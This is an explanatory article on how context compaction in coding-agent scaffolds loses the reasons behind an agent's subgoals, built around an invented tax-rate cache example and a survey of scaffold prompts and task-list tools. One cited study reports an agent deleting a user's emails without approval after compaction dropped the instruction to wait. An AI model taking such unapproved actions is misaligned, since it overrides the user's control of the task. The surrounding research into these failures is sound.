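# How language-model agents lose the reasons for their subgoals when their context is compacted

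## What is the rationale of a subgoal, and what does an agent use it for?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop of reasoning, tool calls and observed results. Coding assistants that read, change and test a program for hours at a time are a familiar example. On a long task, an agent sets itself subgoals, which it pursues because they serve a further goal. The rationale of a subgoal is the reason it serves the overall goal, including the facts that reason depends on.

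Long tasks also produce more text than a model can read at once, so the program around the model occasionally replaces older history with something shorter, usually a summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary tends to keep what the agent was doing and what comes next. If it leaves out why, the agent may keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves a purpose.

### The agent loop and compaction

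The scaffold is the program around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a block of text, and the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the call, appends the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these calls.

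A model's context is the text it receives at one step, and it serves as the agent's working state. According to *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it accumulates observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum length of its context in tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still in it, so many scaffolds compact the context well before the window is full.

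Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes compaction in Pi, another coding agent. Before compaction, the context holds the standing instructions and tool definitions, then the older turns, then the recent ones. Compaction replaces the older turns with a summary and leaves the recent turns unchanged. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift of workers gives the next, though scaffolds differ in what the summary should contain.

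The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the agent does not act on it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that summarizing the whole record afresh for every query would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, given an 800,000-token history, a 100,000-token summary and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Scaffolds therefore carry the summary forward, and each later compaction starts from the previous one's output, so whatever one compaction discards no longer reaches the model.

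### An invented example: the tax-rate cache

Suppose an agent must bring a shop's checkout time under 300 ms. It times the checkout and finds that each call to an outside tax service takes 400 ms. As long as the checkout waits for that call, it will miss the target no matter what else the agent speeds up. So the agent adds a subgoal to its plan, "cache tax rates locally", meaning that the shop will keep its own copy of the rates so the checkout doesn't have to wait for the service.

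The rationale here is that the checkout must finish within 300 ms but waits 400 ms for the tax service, and a local copy would remove that wait. The user set the 300 ms target. The rest are facts about the shop's systems, any of which can change.

The scaffold compacts the history when the cache is half built. This timing is realistic; *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticizes scaffolds that compact at fixed intervals because they often do so in the middle of an active subgoal. The new summary contains the 300 ms target and the line "next: finish the tax-rate cache", but not the reason the shop needs the cache. Later, the agent reads a log in which the tax service responds in 20 ms.

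If the reason is still in the context, the agent can compare the 20 ms with the 400 ms. The call now uses a fifteenth of the budget, and a cache could save at most 20 ms. The sensible step is to stop, time the checkout again and see whether anything else is slow.

If the reason is missing, nothing in the context connects the number in the log line to the cache. The agent may infer that the cache was added for speed because the project is about speed, but shops also cache tax rates to keep selling during an outage or to avoid a fee for each lookup. In either case, the cache would still be needed after the service got faster. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns of losing "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". The 400 ms figure is an example, because it looks like just an old measurement until the new one arrives.

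If the agent finished the cache, the code would also run without errors, the tests would pass, and the checkout might even be 20 ms faster. But the shop would have paid for a component that someone must maintain, and that charges customers the wrong tax whenever a rate changes before the cached copy is updated.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because every step after the summary replaces the history follows from the summary, so the agent's behaviour stays consistent with whatever is wrong in it.

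### Four uses of a rationale

The idea of storing reasons with a plan is older than language models. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) contrasted plans that include their rationale with traditional plans, which are sequences of actions. A task list that has lost its reasons in compaction is a plan of the second kind. An agent can still work from it, but gets much less help with four decisions.

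An agent can also use a rationale to decide when to drop a subgoal, because the facts in the rationale are the ones to watch. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) applied this idea in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* to programs that plan while the world changes. Such a program cannot monitor everything, so theirs monitors the features that figure in the reasons for its decisions so far. For the cache, that feature is the response time of the tax service. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), when a monitored feature changes, the planner considers whether the change affects the plan and, if so, how to repair it. An agent without the rationale can read the same log but has no cue that it matters.

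*A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* says that a planner relies on recorded reasons when it must retract past decisions, but doesn't need them if it only refines its plan by adding steps and constraints. An agent that completes the cache is refining its plan, so the bare task list is enough. Abandoning the cache would retract a decision, so the agent would need the reason for it.

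Knowing the reason for a subgoal helps an agent judge whether another means would do. Suppose the service still takes 400 ms, and the agent discovers that the service's licence forbids shops to store the rates. An agent with only the plan item can try a different way of caching, or give up. An agent that also has the reason can look for any way to remove the wait from the checkout. For example, it might request the rate as soon as the customer types an address, while they are still choosing a delivery date.

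An agent uses the rationale to judge how much effort the subgoal deserves. A 400 ms wait is longer than the entire budget, so the task fails unless the agent deals with it, and several days' work would be reasonable. If the call had taken 30 ms, an identically worded plan item might deserve an hour at the end, if there was time.

An agent uses the reason for a subgoal to decide how far the subgoal extends. "Cache tax rates locally" could cover the rates used by the checkout, the nightly invoice run, the sales reports, or all three. If the reason is that the checkout waits too long for the tax service, the cache must hold the rates that the checkout looks up. It need not serve the invoice run or the reports, which may call the same service but don't keep customers waiting. The agent can also infer from the reason that the work is complete once the checkout no longer waits for the service.

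Chen and colleagues found a real coding session in which an agent was asked to remove the calls to a function from one file and leave them alone in another. After the agent finished the first file, the scaffold compacted the history, and the summary changed the task to removing the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. The summary distorted the scope of the task rather than a reason, so this case is related to the cache example but is not another instance of it. Still, a reason in the context is one thing that can expose a distorted scope.

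### Unsupported and obsolete subgoals

A subgoal is unsupported if it is still in the context but its rationale no longer is, even if that rationale still holds. It is obsolete if its rationale no longer holds, whether or not the rationale is still in the context.

| | Reason still true (service takes 400 ms) | Reason no longer true (service takes 20 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason in the context** | The agent builds the cache and has grounds for it. | Obsolete. The agent can compare the figures and drop the cache. |
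| **Reason missing from the context** | Unsupported. The agent builds the cache without grounds, and the cache is still worth having. | Unsupported and obsolete. The agent builds a cache that serves nothing, and the context gives it no ground to stop. |

The bottom right cell contains the harm that concerns us, in which an agent works on a subgoal to no purpose because it has lost the reason for it. An agent in the top right cell may also keep working on the subgoal, but it has what it needs to stop. Formal accounts of commitment deal with when it should drop the subgoal.

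In the bottom left cell, the loss does no damage as long as the agent sticks to its list. But the agent might delete a useful step, because a step with no stated reason can look unnecessary. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a test of planning in a grid world, contains an example. Whenever a mission requires picking something up, the benchmark's OmniBot adds a subgoal to put it down again, even if the mission doesn't ask for that. In one mission, the agent must pick up a grey ball and then go to the ball in front of it. While the agent holds the grey ball, that ball is no longer on the grid and the agent can't satisfy the second instruction, so an agent that deleted the drop subgoal would fail.

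Counting missing reasons would therefore overstate the harm from pursuing subgoals whose reasons no longer hold. If a reason deleted by compaction stays true, the agent may never need it. The harm also depends on how often reasons stop being true during a task, which varies. A physical constant won't change during a coding session, but a response time may change within hours.

### Lost facts, lost goals and lost instructions

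Compaction can remove more than reasons, and most measurements so far concern these other losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write that an agent can silently lose task constraints, instructions and the reasoning behind earlier decisions. Scores on finished tasks do not distinguish between these kinds of loss. For example, *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that on tasks an agent had reliably solved before compaction, success rates afterwards were between 46.0% and 68.5%, depending on which model wrote the summary.

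In the simplest case, compaction loses a fact. Chen and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that had to find a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. The agent had partly verified Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian, but the summary listed only the last two. Tom was the right answer, and the agent never went back to him. The subgoal of checking the candidates and the reason for it still made sense, but the list was incomplete.

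A rationale connects facts to a goal, and a summary can keep the facts but lose the connection. The shop's summary might have kept "tax service: 400 ms" under measurements and "finish the cache" under next steps without linking the two. Chen and colleagues test summaries separately for the facts that the agent's next steps rely on and for the agent's intention, because a summary can preserve one without the other. The line "next: finish the tax-rate cache" could pass both tests even though it omits the rationale, because it preserves the agent's intention and the next few steps of coding may not require any response times.

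Losing the overall goal is more drastic than losing a rationale. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a session in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file. The agent reads the file, patches it and runs the tests, whose output is so long that it triggers compaction. Depending on what survives, the agent may lose its decision about the fix, the details of the failed tests, or the user's request itself. In the shop example, losing the 300 ms target would leave every item on the list without a purpose. When only a rationale disappears, the summary still contains a goal and a next step, so a reader would have little reason to think it incomplete.

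Most of the evidence is about lost instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study side constraints, which are a user's standing instructions on how a task may be done. Removing one changes which behaviour is acceptable but not the task's goal. In their main example, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

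That result does not carry over directly to reasons. A side constraint comes from the user and holds until the user revokes it or its scope ends, so a scaffold can copy it word for word and the copy stays valid. A rationale is usually the agent's own conclusion, and it can go out of date even when copied faithfully. The agent should also treat the two differently when circumstances change. Suppose the tax service now answers in 20 ms. If the shop's owner ordered the cache, the agent should report this to the owner instead of cancelling the work, but if the cache was the agent's own idea, the agent should drop it. An agent that has only the line "Next: finish the tax-rate cache" cannot tell which case it is in.

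## How do scaffolds shorten a history, and what do they ask to be kept?

An agent resumes with only the line "next: finish the tax-rate cache" unless the scaffold gives it more. Developers decide when compaction starts, which text the scaffold copies unchanged and what happens to the rest. The compactor is the model or procedure that produces the shortened context. In most coding agents, the model doing the task is also the compactor, so it writes the summary it will later resume from. Engineers call this self-summarization.

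### One compaction, step by step

The scaffold counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction when the count reaches a threshold. According to Salle and colleagues, most scaffolds set this threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Inspect's *Compaction*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, gives a default of 90%. OpenCode's *Compaction*, the manual page for an open-source coding agent, gives about 85%, and the company agent in *Building an internal agent* compacts at 80%. Most scaffolds also let the user start compaction with a command.

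The compaction threshold determines how many compactions a task goes through, and the agent can lose the reason for a subgoal at each one. Salle and colleagues ran agents in OpenCode on long tasks and varied the threshold. At 160,000 tokens, runs averaged about 28 compactions with GPT-5.3-Codex, 15 with GPT-5.4 and 5 with Claude Opus 4.6. The counts differ because some models fill their context much faster than others. At 380,000 tokens, none of the three averaged more than two.

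Scaffolds also differ in when they compact. Pi normally waits until the agent has finished answering the user, but compacts earlier if the provider rejects a request as too long. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that Codex can compact either before a user's turn or in the middle of one. Cline, another of the 13, gives the model a tool to request compaction itself.

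Codex and OpenCode then request a summary by appending an instruction to the existing history and sending the whole thing to the model. Pi builds a separate request. It sets aside roughly the last 20,000 tokens, which Earendil puts at 5 to 20 turns, converts the older messages to plain text, and sends them under a system prompt that begins "you are a context summarization assistant". One advantage is that a different model can write the summary without unnecessary cost.

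This choice affects how much of the history the compactor can use. Suppose the agent timed the tax service early on and has spent the last dozen turns writing the cache. OpenCode's compactor reads both parts, so it can connect the current work to the old measurement. Pi's compactor reads only the older part, so it has to select which findings to keep without the recent work that depends on them. The older part may be enough to show why the measurement matters if the agent explained its plan at the time, but it gives less evidence if the connection only became clear during the coding.

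When the summary is ready, the scaffold combines it with part of the earlier conversation to form the new context. OpenCode keeps about 15,000 tokens of recent conversation, and Pi keeps 20,000. According to *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), a survey by Pi's developer, Codex keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's recent messages, while the agent's own messages and tool results are covered only by the summary. The code change that introduced compaction in Codex, *feat: context compaction*, kept all of the user's earlier messages.

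Codex is more likely to keep the user's instructions than the agent's reasons. If the shop's owner wrote "leave the invoice run alone", Codex may copy that sentence word for word. The agent's reason for the cache was never in a user message, so it survives only if the summary includes it. In Pi and OpenCode, the reason also survives while it is recent, but a long stretch of coding will push it out of the part the scaffold copies.

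Salle and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement, in which the summary replaced the entire history, including the message that set the task. The new context contained only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Finally, the scaffold has to restart the agent. Codex adds a preface, which badlogic quotes from the repository, describing the summary as another model's "summary of its thinking process" and telling the agent to build on the work already done and avoid duplicating it. But the request that produced the summary lists progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and data, and does not mention thinking. An agent that takes the preface literally may assume that the summary contains all the reasoning that mattered. In the version badlogic examined, OpenCode added a message telling the agent to continue if it had next steps.

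OpenCode now has an experimental option that spreads these stages out. It starts writing the summary at 85% of the threshold, lets the agent keep working, and swaps the summary in when the context reaches the threshold. The scaffold keeps everything written in between unchanged, so any reason the agent states in that interval survives this compaction, but the next one may remove it.

### Each summary starts from the last one

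Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, express the procedure as a rule. In simplified notation, let c be the current context, x the agent's next action together with its result, B the budget in tokens and C the compactor. Then:

```
next context = c + x          if c + x fits within B
next context = C(c + x; B)    otherwise
```

The context grows until it no longer fits, and then C replaces it. Jiang and colleagues use a version of C that keeps the task instruction word for word, adds a summary that the model writes from its current context, and ends with the last k actions and their results. They set k to 1 in their experiments, so apart from the task instruction, everything before the agent's latest action reaches the next context only through the summary.

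Because C works on the current context, each summary after the first draws on the previous summary and on whatever has happened since. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, Pi passes the compactor the previous summary along with the messages that have become old since then. *Pi Coding Agent*, an analysis of the source code (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), reports that Pi has a separate prompt for the first compaction. OpenCode also updates the existing summary.

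If the first summary omits the 400 ms figure, the second can include it only if the recent messages that the scaffold copied contained it or the agent has come across it again.

Such losses can add up quickly. Suppose that each compaction keeps a given reason with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The reason then has a 59% chance of surviving 5 compactions, a 21% chance of surviving 15, and a 5% chance of surviving 28. Salle and colleagues counted 5, 15 and 28 compactions on average for their three models at the low threshold, but the 90% is invented. Independence is also doubtful, because a reason that one summary states clearly is probably easier to copy into the next than it was to extract from a hundred pages of logs. For the rules that users set, Salle and colleagues did observe losses that grew with the number of compactions.

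A reason that survives every compaction may still be out of date. For example, "the tax service takes 400 ms" doesn't show when the measurement was taken. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that operate desktop and web software, addresses a narrow version of this problem. Screen coordinates become useless when a page changes, so the scaffold removes old coordinates before it requests a summary. It also instructs the compactor to distinguish commands the agent issued from effects it observed. Adding a date to each measurement would be a similar and easy precaution.

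### Other ways to shorten a history

Of the 13 agents Rombaut studied, five summarize automatically when the history reaches a token threshold: Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode. Others delete or hide text by rule, or structure the work so that no single history grows very long. These designs remove different parts of the record, and any of those parts can contain the reason for a subgoal.

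The crudest rule is to delete the oldest turns. This is especially likely to delete reasons, because an agent normally finds the reason for a subgoal before it starts the work. In the shop example, the rule would delete the timing run and keep the edits to the cache. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, a framework for personal agents, object that such truncation preserves "recency, not relevance". It removes constraints from early in the session and keeps recent observations of little value. Moatless Tools, one of the agents that Rombaut examined, also fills its budget starting with the most recent material, but it can replace an observation with a short summary.

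Clearing old tool outputs does less harm to reasons. The version of OpenCode in badlogic's survey protected the latest 40,000 tokens of output and cleared older output only when that would free at least 20,000 tokens. In the implementation that Salle and colleagues tested, the agent's own messages and the tool's name and arguments stay in the context, and a short placeholder replaces the result. If the agent wrote "the tax call takes 400 ms, so I'll cache the rates", it keeps its reason and loses only the evidence, which it can get again by repeating the command. But an agent that went straight from the timing results to a new plan item without explaining why would lose the timing figure behind that item when the output was cleared.

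Much of an agent's explanation never appears in its messages. Many models write their intermediate thinking in reasoning blocks, which the scaffold stores apart from the visible messages and sometimes deletes to save space. The deleted blocks may hold the only record of why the agent thought a subgoal was worth pursuing. Salle and colleagues tested the effect of deleting all but the latest reasoning blocks before each summary, which left the compactor mainly with messages and tool calls. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning research, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop.

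Lost reasons could explain GPT-5.4's result, but reasoning blocks also contain calculations, observations and unfinished plans, and we can't tell from the score which of these mattered. The models might differ because of how much each explains in its visible messages, which a scaffold can influence. Jiang and colleagues ran their model with thinking mode off and, in software tasks, told it to explain briefly before each tool call "why the next action is useful". An agent that follows this instruction puts its reasons in the text that the compactor reads.

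A scaffold can also save the full transcript to a file before it compacts. In Salle and colleagues' implementation, the file holds every message and tool result, and the summary tells the agent where to find it. *Building an internal agent* describes an agent with the same option. The full history remains available, but the agent has to open the file and know what to look for. On PaperBench, the saved transcript made little difference to the two models with the largest context windows, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it than without it (about 0.24 against 0.38). If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect warns it before compaction to save what it needs.

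Context-Folding, a method that Salle and colleagues describe, shortens the history one subtask at a time. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, works there and then replaces the branch's steps with a short summary. Folding preserves the reason for opening the branch, because that reason is in the main history. Reasons found inside the branch are kept only if the summary includes them. Suppose the agent opens a branch to find out why the checkout is slow. If the branch returns "cache tax rates locally", the main history gains a subgoal without its reason. If it returns "the checkout waits 400 ms for the tax service", the agent can choose the remedy itself and will know why it chose it.

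Amp, another coding agent in badlogic's survey, lets the user decide when to shorten the history. The user specifies a goal for the next task, and Amp extracts the relevant information from the old conversation into the first message of a new one. A goal such as "get the checkout under 300 ms" would make the measurement relevant, but "finish the tax-rate cache" might not. Some research systems select old messages to keep instead of summarizing them. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can bring back a failure trace together with the diagnosis that relied on it.

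Users can read what the agent will resume from in all these designs, but they can't when the provider does the compaction. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex sends the history of a session with an OpenAI-hosted model to OpenAI, which returns an encrypted block of data. Codex includes the block in later requests, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it, add a handoff message and feed the result to the model. The encryption prevents tampering with the summary, for example to plant instructions for the agent, but it also keeps the user from seeing whether the summary contains any reasons. OpenCode supports this kind of compaction too. According to OpenCode, the block works only with the provider and model that produced it. If the user switches models, OpenCode returns to the original conversation.

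Outsiders can still test an encrypted summary by its effects. They could give an agent a subgoal with a stated reason, trigger compaction, change the fact behind the reason and see whether the agent reacts. Pi's users don't need this test because Pi stores its summaries as plain text. They can look for the 400 ms and add it if it is missing.

### What the prompts request

When a model writes the summary, developers influence its content mainly through the prompt. The table compares published prompts with official descriptions of them. "Not listed" means that a description omits the item, but the full prompt may still contain it.

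| Scaffold | Source of the wording | Next steps | Decisions | Reasons | A reason for each next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, 2025 | Prompt in badlogic, December 2025 | Yes | Technical decisions | For technical decisions | No |
| OpenCode, version 2 | Manual of OpenCode | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Codex | Prompt in badlogic, December 2025 | Yes | Key decisions | No | No |
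| Pi | Pi's summary template | Yes | Key decisions | One for each decision | No |
| Claude Code | Unofficial copy in badlogic, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inspect | Manual of Inspect | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| NorthCUA | *NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026 | As open items | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

All seven published prompts cover the remaining work, and five mention decisions. Only OpenCode's 2025 prompt and Pi's template explicitly request reasons, and both request them for decisions. None requires a reason for each next step.

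The last line of OpenCode's list reads "Important technical decisions and why they were made". A compactor that follows it might record that the agent chose a local cache because the tax service takes 400 ms, and then list "finish the cache" under the work to be done. An agent that reads both lines can connect the task to its reason. But the prompt requires the reason only if the compactor classifies the cache as an important technical decision rather than as one more task.

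In the code that runs OpenCode's compaction, badlogic found a second instruction, which OpenCode placed after the conversation it sent to the model. The instruction was to preserve what the model had accomplished, the work in progress, the files involved, the next steps and the user's key requests or constraints. This list omitted decisions and reasons, although the first set of instructions had included reasons.

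Reasons seem to have had no obvious place in the summaries. Salle and colleagues used the prompt that mentions reasons, and they describe the summaries from one of their benchmarks as typically having sections for the goal, instructions, discoveries, accomplishments and relevant files. A reason could appear under discoveries, but it might look like any other fact there. The manual for version 2 lists objectives, decisions, completed and active work, blockers and next moves, but not the reasons for any of them. Its example summary contains an objective, "Finish the authentication migration", and two next moves without reasons.

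Codex's prompt has one line for "Current progress and key decisions made" and another for the clear next steps. A summary could satisfy every line and still omit the reason for the cache. Jiang and colleagues train their model with a nearly identical prompt, so research on better compaction can repeat this omission. But a compactor may include a reason under "important context", which is broad enough to cover almost anything.

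Pi comes closest to storing a reason with the thing it justifies. In December 2025 badlogic drafted a prompt for Pi that listed key decisions among the constraints and did not mention reasons. The template Pi adopted follows each decision with a slot for its rationale. An empty slot is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a paragraph, both for the compactor and for a user who reads the result. However, the next steps are in a separate numbered list without rationale slots. The template therefore has a place for the reason behind the cache if the agent chose it as a key decision, but not for the reason behind a smaller subgoal that never counted as a decision.

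The entry for Claude Code is less certain than the others because Anthropic distributes the program without its source code, and badlogic took the wording from a Reddit post. The wording lists accomplishments, current work, files, next steps and the user's requests or constraints, but not decisions. It has had some influence whether or not it is authentic, because *Building an internal agent* describes adopting the prompt that Reddit users attribute to Claude Code.

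Users can give some compactors extra instructions. Claude Code accepts them with its compaction command, and one of badlogic's examples is "summarize only the TODOs", which would likely produce a list of subgoals without reasons. A user could also ask for the reason for every open item and the measurement behind it. Inspect has a similar setting, with a suggested focus on code snippets and technical decisions.

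Rombaut found that Gemini CLI is the only one of the 13 agents that checks its own compaction. After the summary is written, it runs another turn in which the model looks for critical information that the summary has lost. This check could recover the 400 ms if the model counts it as critical. The compactor already had to make that judgment when it wrote the summary, but a second look may still catch an oversight.

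SemaClaw's summary preserves active constraints, open decisions and the state of completed tasks, and discards the exploration that led to them. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as what the agent needs to continue, "not a verbatim record of how it got there". Discarding the search steps is sensible, since the agent does not need the six commands it ran before it found the slow call. But the same exploration produced the finding that the call takes 400 ms, which is the reason for the cache. A compactor can drop the search and keep the finding if it recognizes that unfinished work still depends on the finding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the compactor must understand the structure of the task to identify what the remaining work depends on.

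A model may omit information from a summary even when explicitly asked for it. Salle and colleagues used a prompt for summaries that included user constraints that should persist, but many summaries still left out the task's rules. The table therefore shows what developers requested, but it is little evidence of how often summaries include it.

### What task-list tools record

Many scaffolds also give the agent a tool for writing down its plan. A task list could preserve the reasons for subgoals through compaction if the scaffold stored the list separately and each item included its reason. Developers revise these tools often, so the fields below are from the late 2025 versions.

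Each item in Claude Code's `TodoWrite` had three fields: the task text, its status, and a second wording to display while the agent worked on it. In LangChain, a software library for building agents, each item in the `write_todos` tool had only the text and status. Codex's `update_plan` had a step and a status for each item, and an optional explanation for the whole update. OpenHands' `task_tracker` gave each item an identifier, a title, a status and free-text notes.

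None of the four tools had a field specifically for the reason behind an item. The agent could put the reason in the notes in OpenHands, or in the task text in any of the tools, as in "cache tax rates locally, because the checkout waits 400 ms for the tax service". No field prompted it to include the reason, though. A short title is also convenient for a user watching the list, which favours writing only "cache tax rates locally".

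Codex's explanation field is the closest thing to a reason for the whole plan, but one explanation covers every item in an update. An agent that adds the cache and four other steps at once may explain the general change of approach but not the individual steps. The explanation is also part of a tool call, so it belongs to the history that Codex replaces at the next compaction.

In the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the agent writes notes as it works and keeps them separate from the history summary. It can record facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints, and a new note can replace an outdated one. For the shop, the agent might record the 400 ms as a fact and the cache as a decision. Both notes would survive compaction, and a later measurement of 20 ms could replace the first. If the decision note didn't include the reason for the cache, the agent would have to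 connect the two notes to realize it should reconsider the cache.

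## Why would reasons drop out while subgoals survive?

Compaction could remove both the subgoal "finish the tax-rate cache" and the reason for it, the 400 ms measurement, or it could keep both. An agent ends up with an unsupported subgoal only if compaction keeps the subgoal but drops the reason. Most of the evidence for the several candidate mechanisms comes from experiments on facts and user constraints. This section calls a mechanism "shown" if someone has observed it directly, "supported" if experiments on other kinds of information suggest it, and "conjectured" if the only support is argument.

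### Summaries serve the next step

Salle and colleagues hypothesize that summaries drop a user's rules because a model writing a summary optimizes for what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules "only to continue correctly". The same could apply to reasons. An agent can finish the tax-rate cache from the plan item alone, and the question of whether to abandon it may never come up.

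Prompts encourage this focus. Codex's prompt, which Yang and colleagues reproduce in full, tells the compactor to be concise and to help the next model "seamlessly continue the work". Training may have the same effect. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent trained to decide when to compact and what to keep. First, a judge corrected the agent's summaries in practice runs, for example by adding a target file that a summary had left out. Further training rewarded the agent for solving the task, with no separate reward for good summaries. That reward favours keeping a reason only if some practice tasks include a change that makes the reason matter.

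*You don't need long context* (2026) compared compactions by how well they preserved accuracy. The best ones contained a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current work, its intentions and next steps, and any material relevant to future execution, including the plan and the criteria for finishing. Reasons aren't listed separately, though they could count as relevant material. Losing them might not lower accuracy unless one of them stopped applying during the task.

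Models can keep precise details through compaction. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data-analysis agents, and on one benchmark most models kept 92–100% of their computed values each time they rewrote their memory. But in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues sampled, instructions about how to work dropped out about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This contrast fits the hypothesis, but the two studies used different tasks and scaffolds. Some rules may also have dropped out because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it, and that explanation doesn't apply to reasons. The hypothesis therefore has some support for constraints but is still a conjecture for reasons.

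### One line against several pieces

Reasons may drop out more often than subgoals because a subgoal fits on one line of a plan, while its reason may be spread across the context. This explanation is a conjecture. In the shop example, the 300 ms target is in a user message, the 400 ms figure is in the output of a timing run, and the thought that connects them may be in a reasoning block. A compactor has to keep or reconstruct all three to preserve the reason. As a made-up example, if each piece had an independent 90% chance of surviving, the whole reason would survive 73% of the time, compared with 90% for the one-line subgoal.

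*Beyond Compaction* makes a similar argument but does not measure the effect. In the original history, a tool call produces an output, which informs a decision, which leads to an action. A prose summary turns this chain into a narrative that no longer shows what led to what. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that a compaction policy may keep decisions while obscuring the tool observations behind them.

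*CompAct-Bench* offers indirect evidence that a fact can survive without the information that makes it useful. In one of its case studies, all twelve compacted contexts kept the central fact, but they differed in how firmly they presented it as established. This difference separated quick successes from runs that ended in exhaustion. A summary could similarly keep the 400 ms figure but lose its link to the cache.

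### Deleted reasoning blocks

A scaffold that deletes an agent's reasoning blocks before summarizing its context can lose the reason for a subgoal, because those blocks may hold the only record of that reason. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic's programming interface offers this deletion as a built-in operation. How often it makes an agent lose a reason is unknown. The subgoal is less likely to be lost, because it usually also appears in the agent's messages, its task list or the code it is editing.

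*Beyond Compaction* proposes deleting old material by rule instead of summarizing it. When the rule trims exploratory work, it removes the reasoning first, on the grounds that later tool calls and decisions reflect the conclusions of that reasoning. In the shop example, the plan does reflect the conclusion, "cache tax rates locally", but it may not reflect the premise, which is the comparison of 400 ms with 300 ms. As a partial safeguard, the scheme does not trim exploratory work while the context contains an action that the agent has declared to depend on it.

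### Repetition

An agent tends to mention its current subgoal many times, for example when it updates its task list or announces the next edit. It may state the reason only once, when it makes the decision. If so, the compactor has more chances to pick up the subgoal than the reason.

Experiments on constraints support part of this account. When Wang and colleagues repeated a constraint across several user turns, compactors retained it more often, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 turns. They also tested a compactor that keeps only the five most recent turns, which retained at most 0.4% of constraints planted once at the start of a session. In real coding sessions, it retained 17.5% of the users' own constraints, and they observed that in some of these sessions the agent had restated the constraint as it worked.

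Most compactors also retained a constraint better when it came late in the history, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its closeness to the instruction that requests the summary. By this pattern, a compactor would be more likely to keep the current subgoal than a reason given hours earlier. But the pattern did not hold in their tool-use sessions, which resemble a coding agent's work more closely than the chat sessions do.

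*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed facts through a much longer run. A coding agent saw ten invented facts once, such as a rollback deadline, and the file that contained them was then deleted. Partway through the run, one of the agent's own searches accidentally brought the facts back into its context. The next two summaries contained all ten, but one compaction later they were gone again. The final summary, after 108 compactions, contained none of them.

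In a second run, the scaffold put the facts back into the context after every compaction, but the final summary still contained none of them. So repeating something does not guarantee that a compactor will keep it. The compactor may have dropped the facts because the agent was not using them, whereas an agent works on its current subgoal all the time. These experiments support the mechanism for constraints and facts, but nobody counted how often the agents restated their subgoals and reasons.

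Repetition may also hide that a subgoal is obsolete because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, it can make an old plan appear current. If the latest messages all mention the cache, little would prompt the compactor to check when the agent last verified that the shop needs it.

### Losses over several compactions

Losses add up over repeated compactions, so if reasons are lost faster than subgoals, some subgoals are left without reasons. Suppose a subgoal that survives a compaction keeps its reason with probability 0.8. After five compactions, about 33% (0.8⁵) of the surviving subgoals still have their reasons. If 98% of subgoals survive each compaction, about 90 of 100 original subgoals are left, roughly 30 with a reason and 60 without.

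The numbers are invented, and like the earlier example with a 90% chance, the calculation assumes that every reason is equally likely to be lost and that the losses are independent. Real reasons probably differ in how easily they are lost. If half had a 95% chance of surviving each compaction and half had a 65% chance, 80% would still survive the first compaction on average, but about 45% would be left after five, because most of the fragile reasons would already be gone. The rules in Salle and colleagues' runs followed this pattern. About 69% survived the first compaction and 36% were left after ten, whereas a constant survival rate would have left under 3%.

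The calculation also assumes that an agent never recovers a lost reason. An agent can recover the figure by timing the tax service again, and new subgoals come with their own reasons, so well over 33% of the subgoals in a working agent's context could have their reasons with them. The effect on the task could still be worse than one would expect from the retention figures. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that task errors grow faster than linearly with the number of irreversible compactions, because a mistake in one summary also affects the next.

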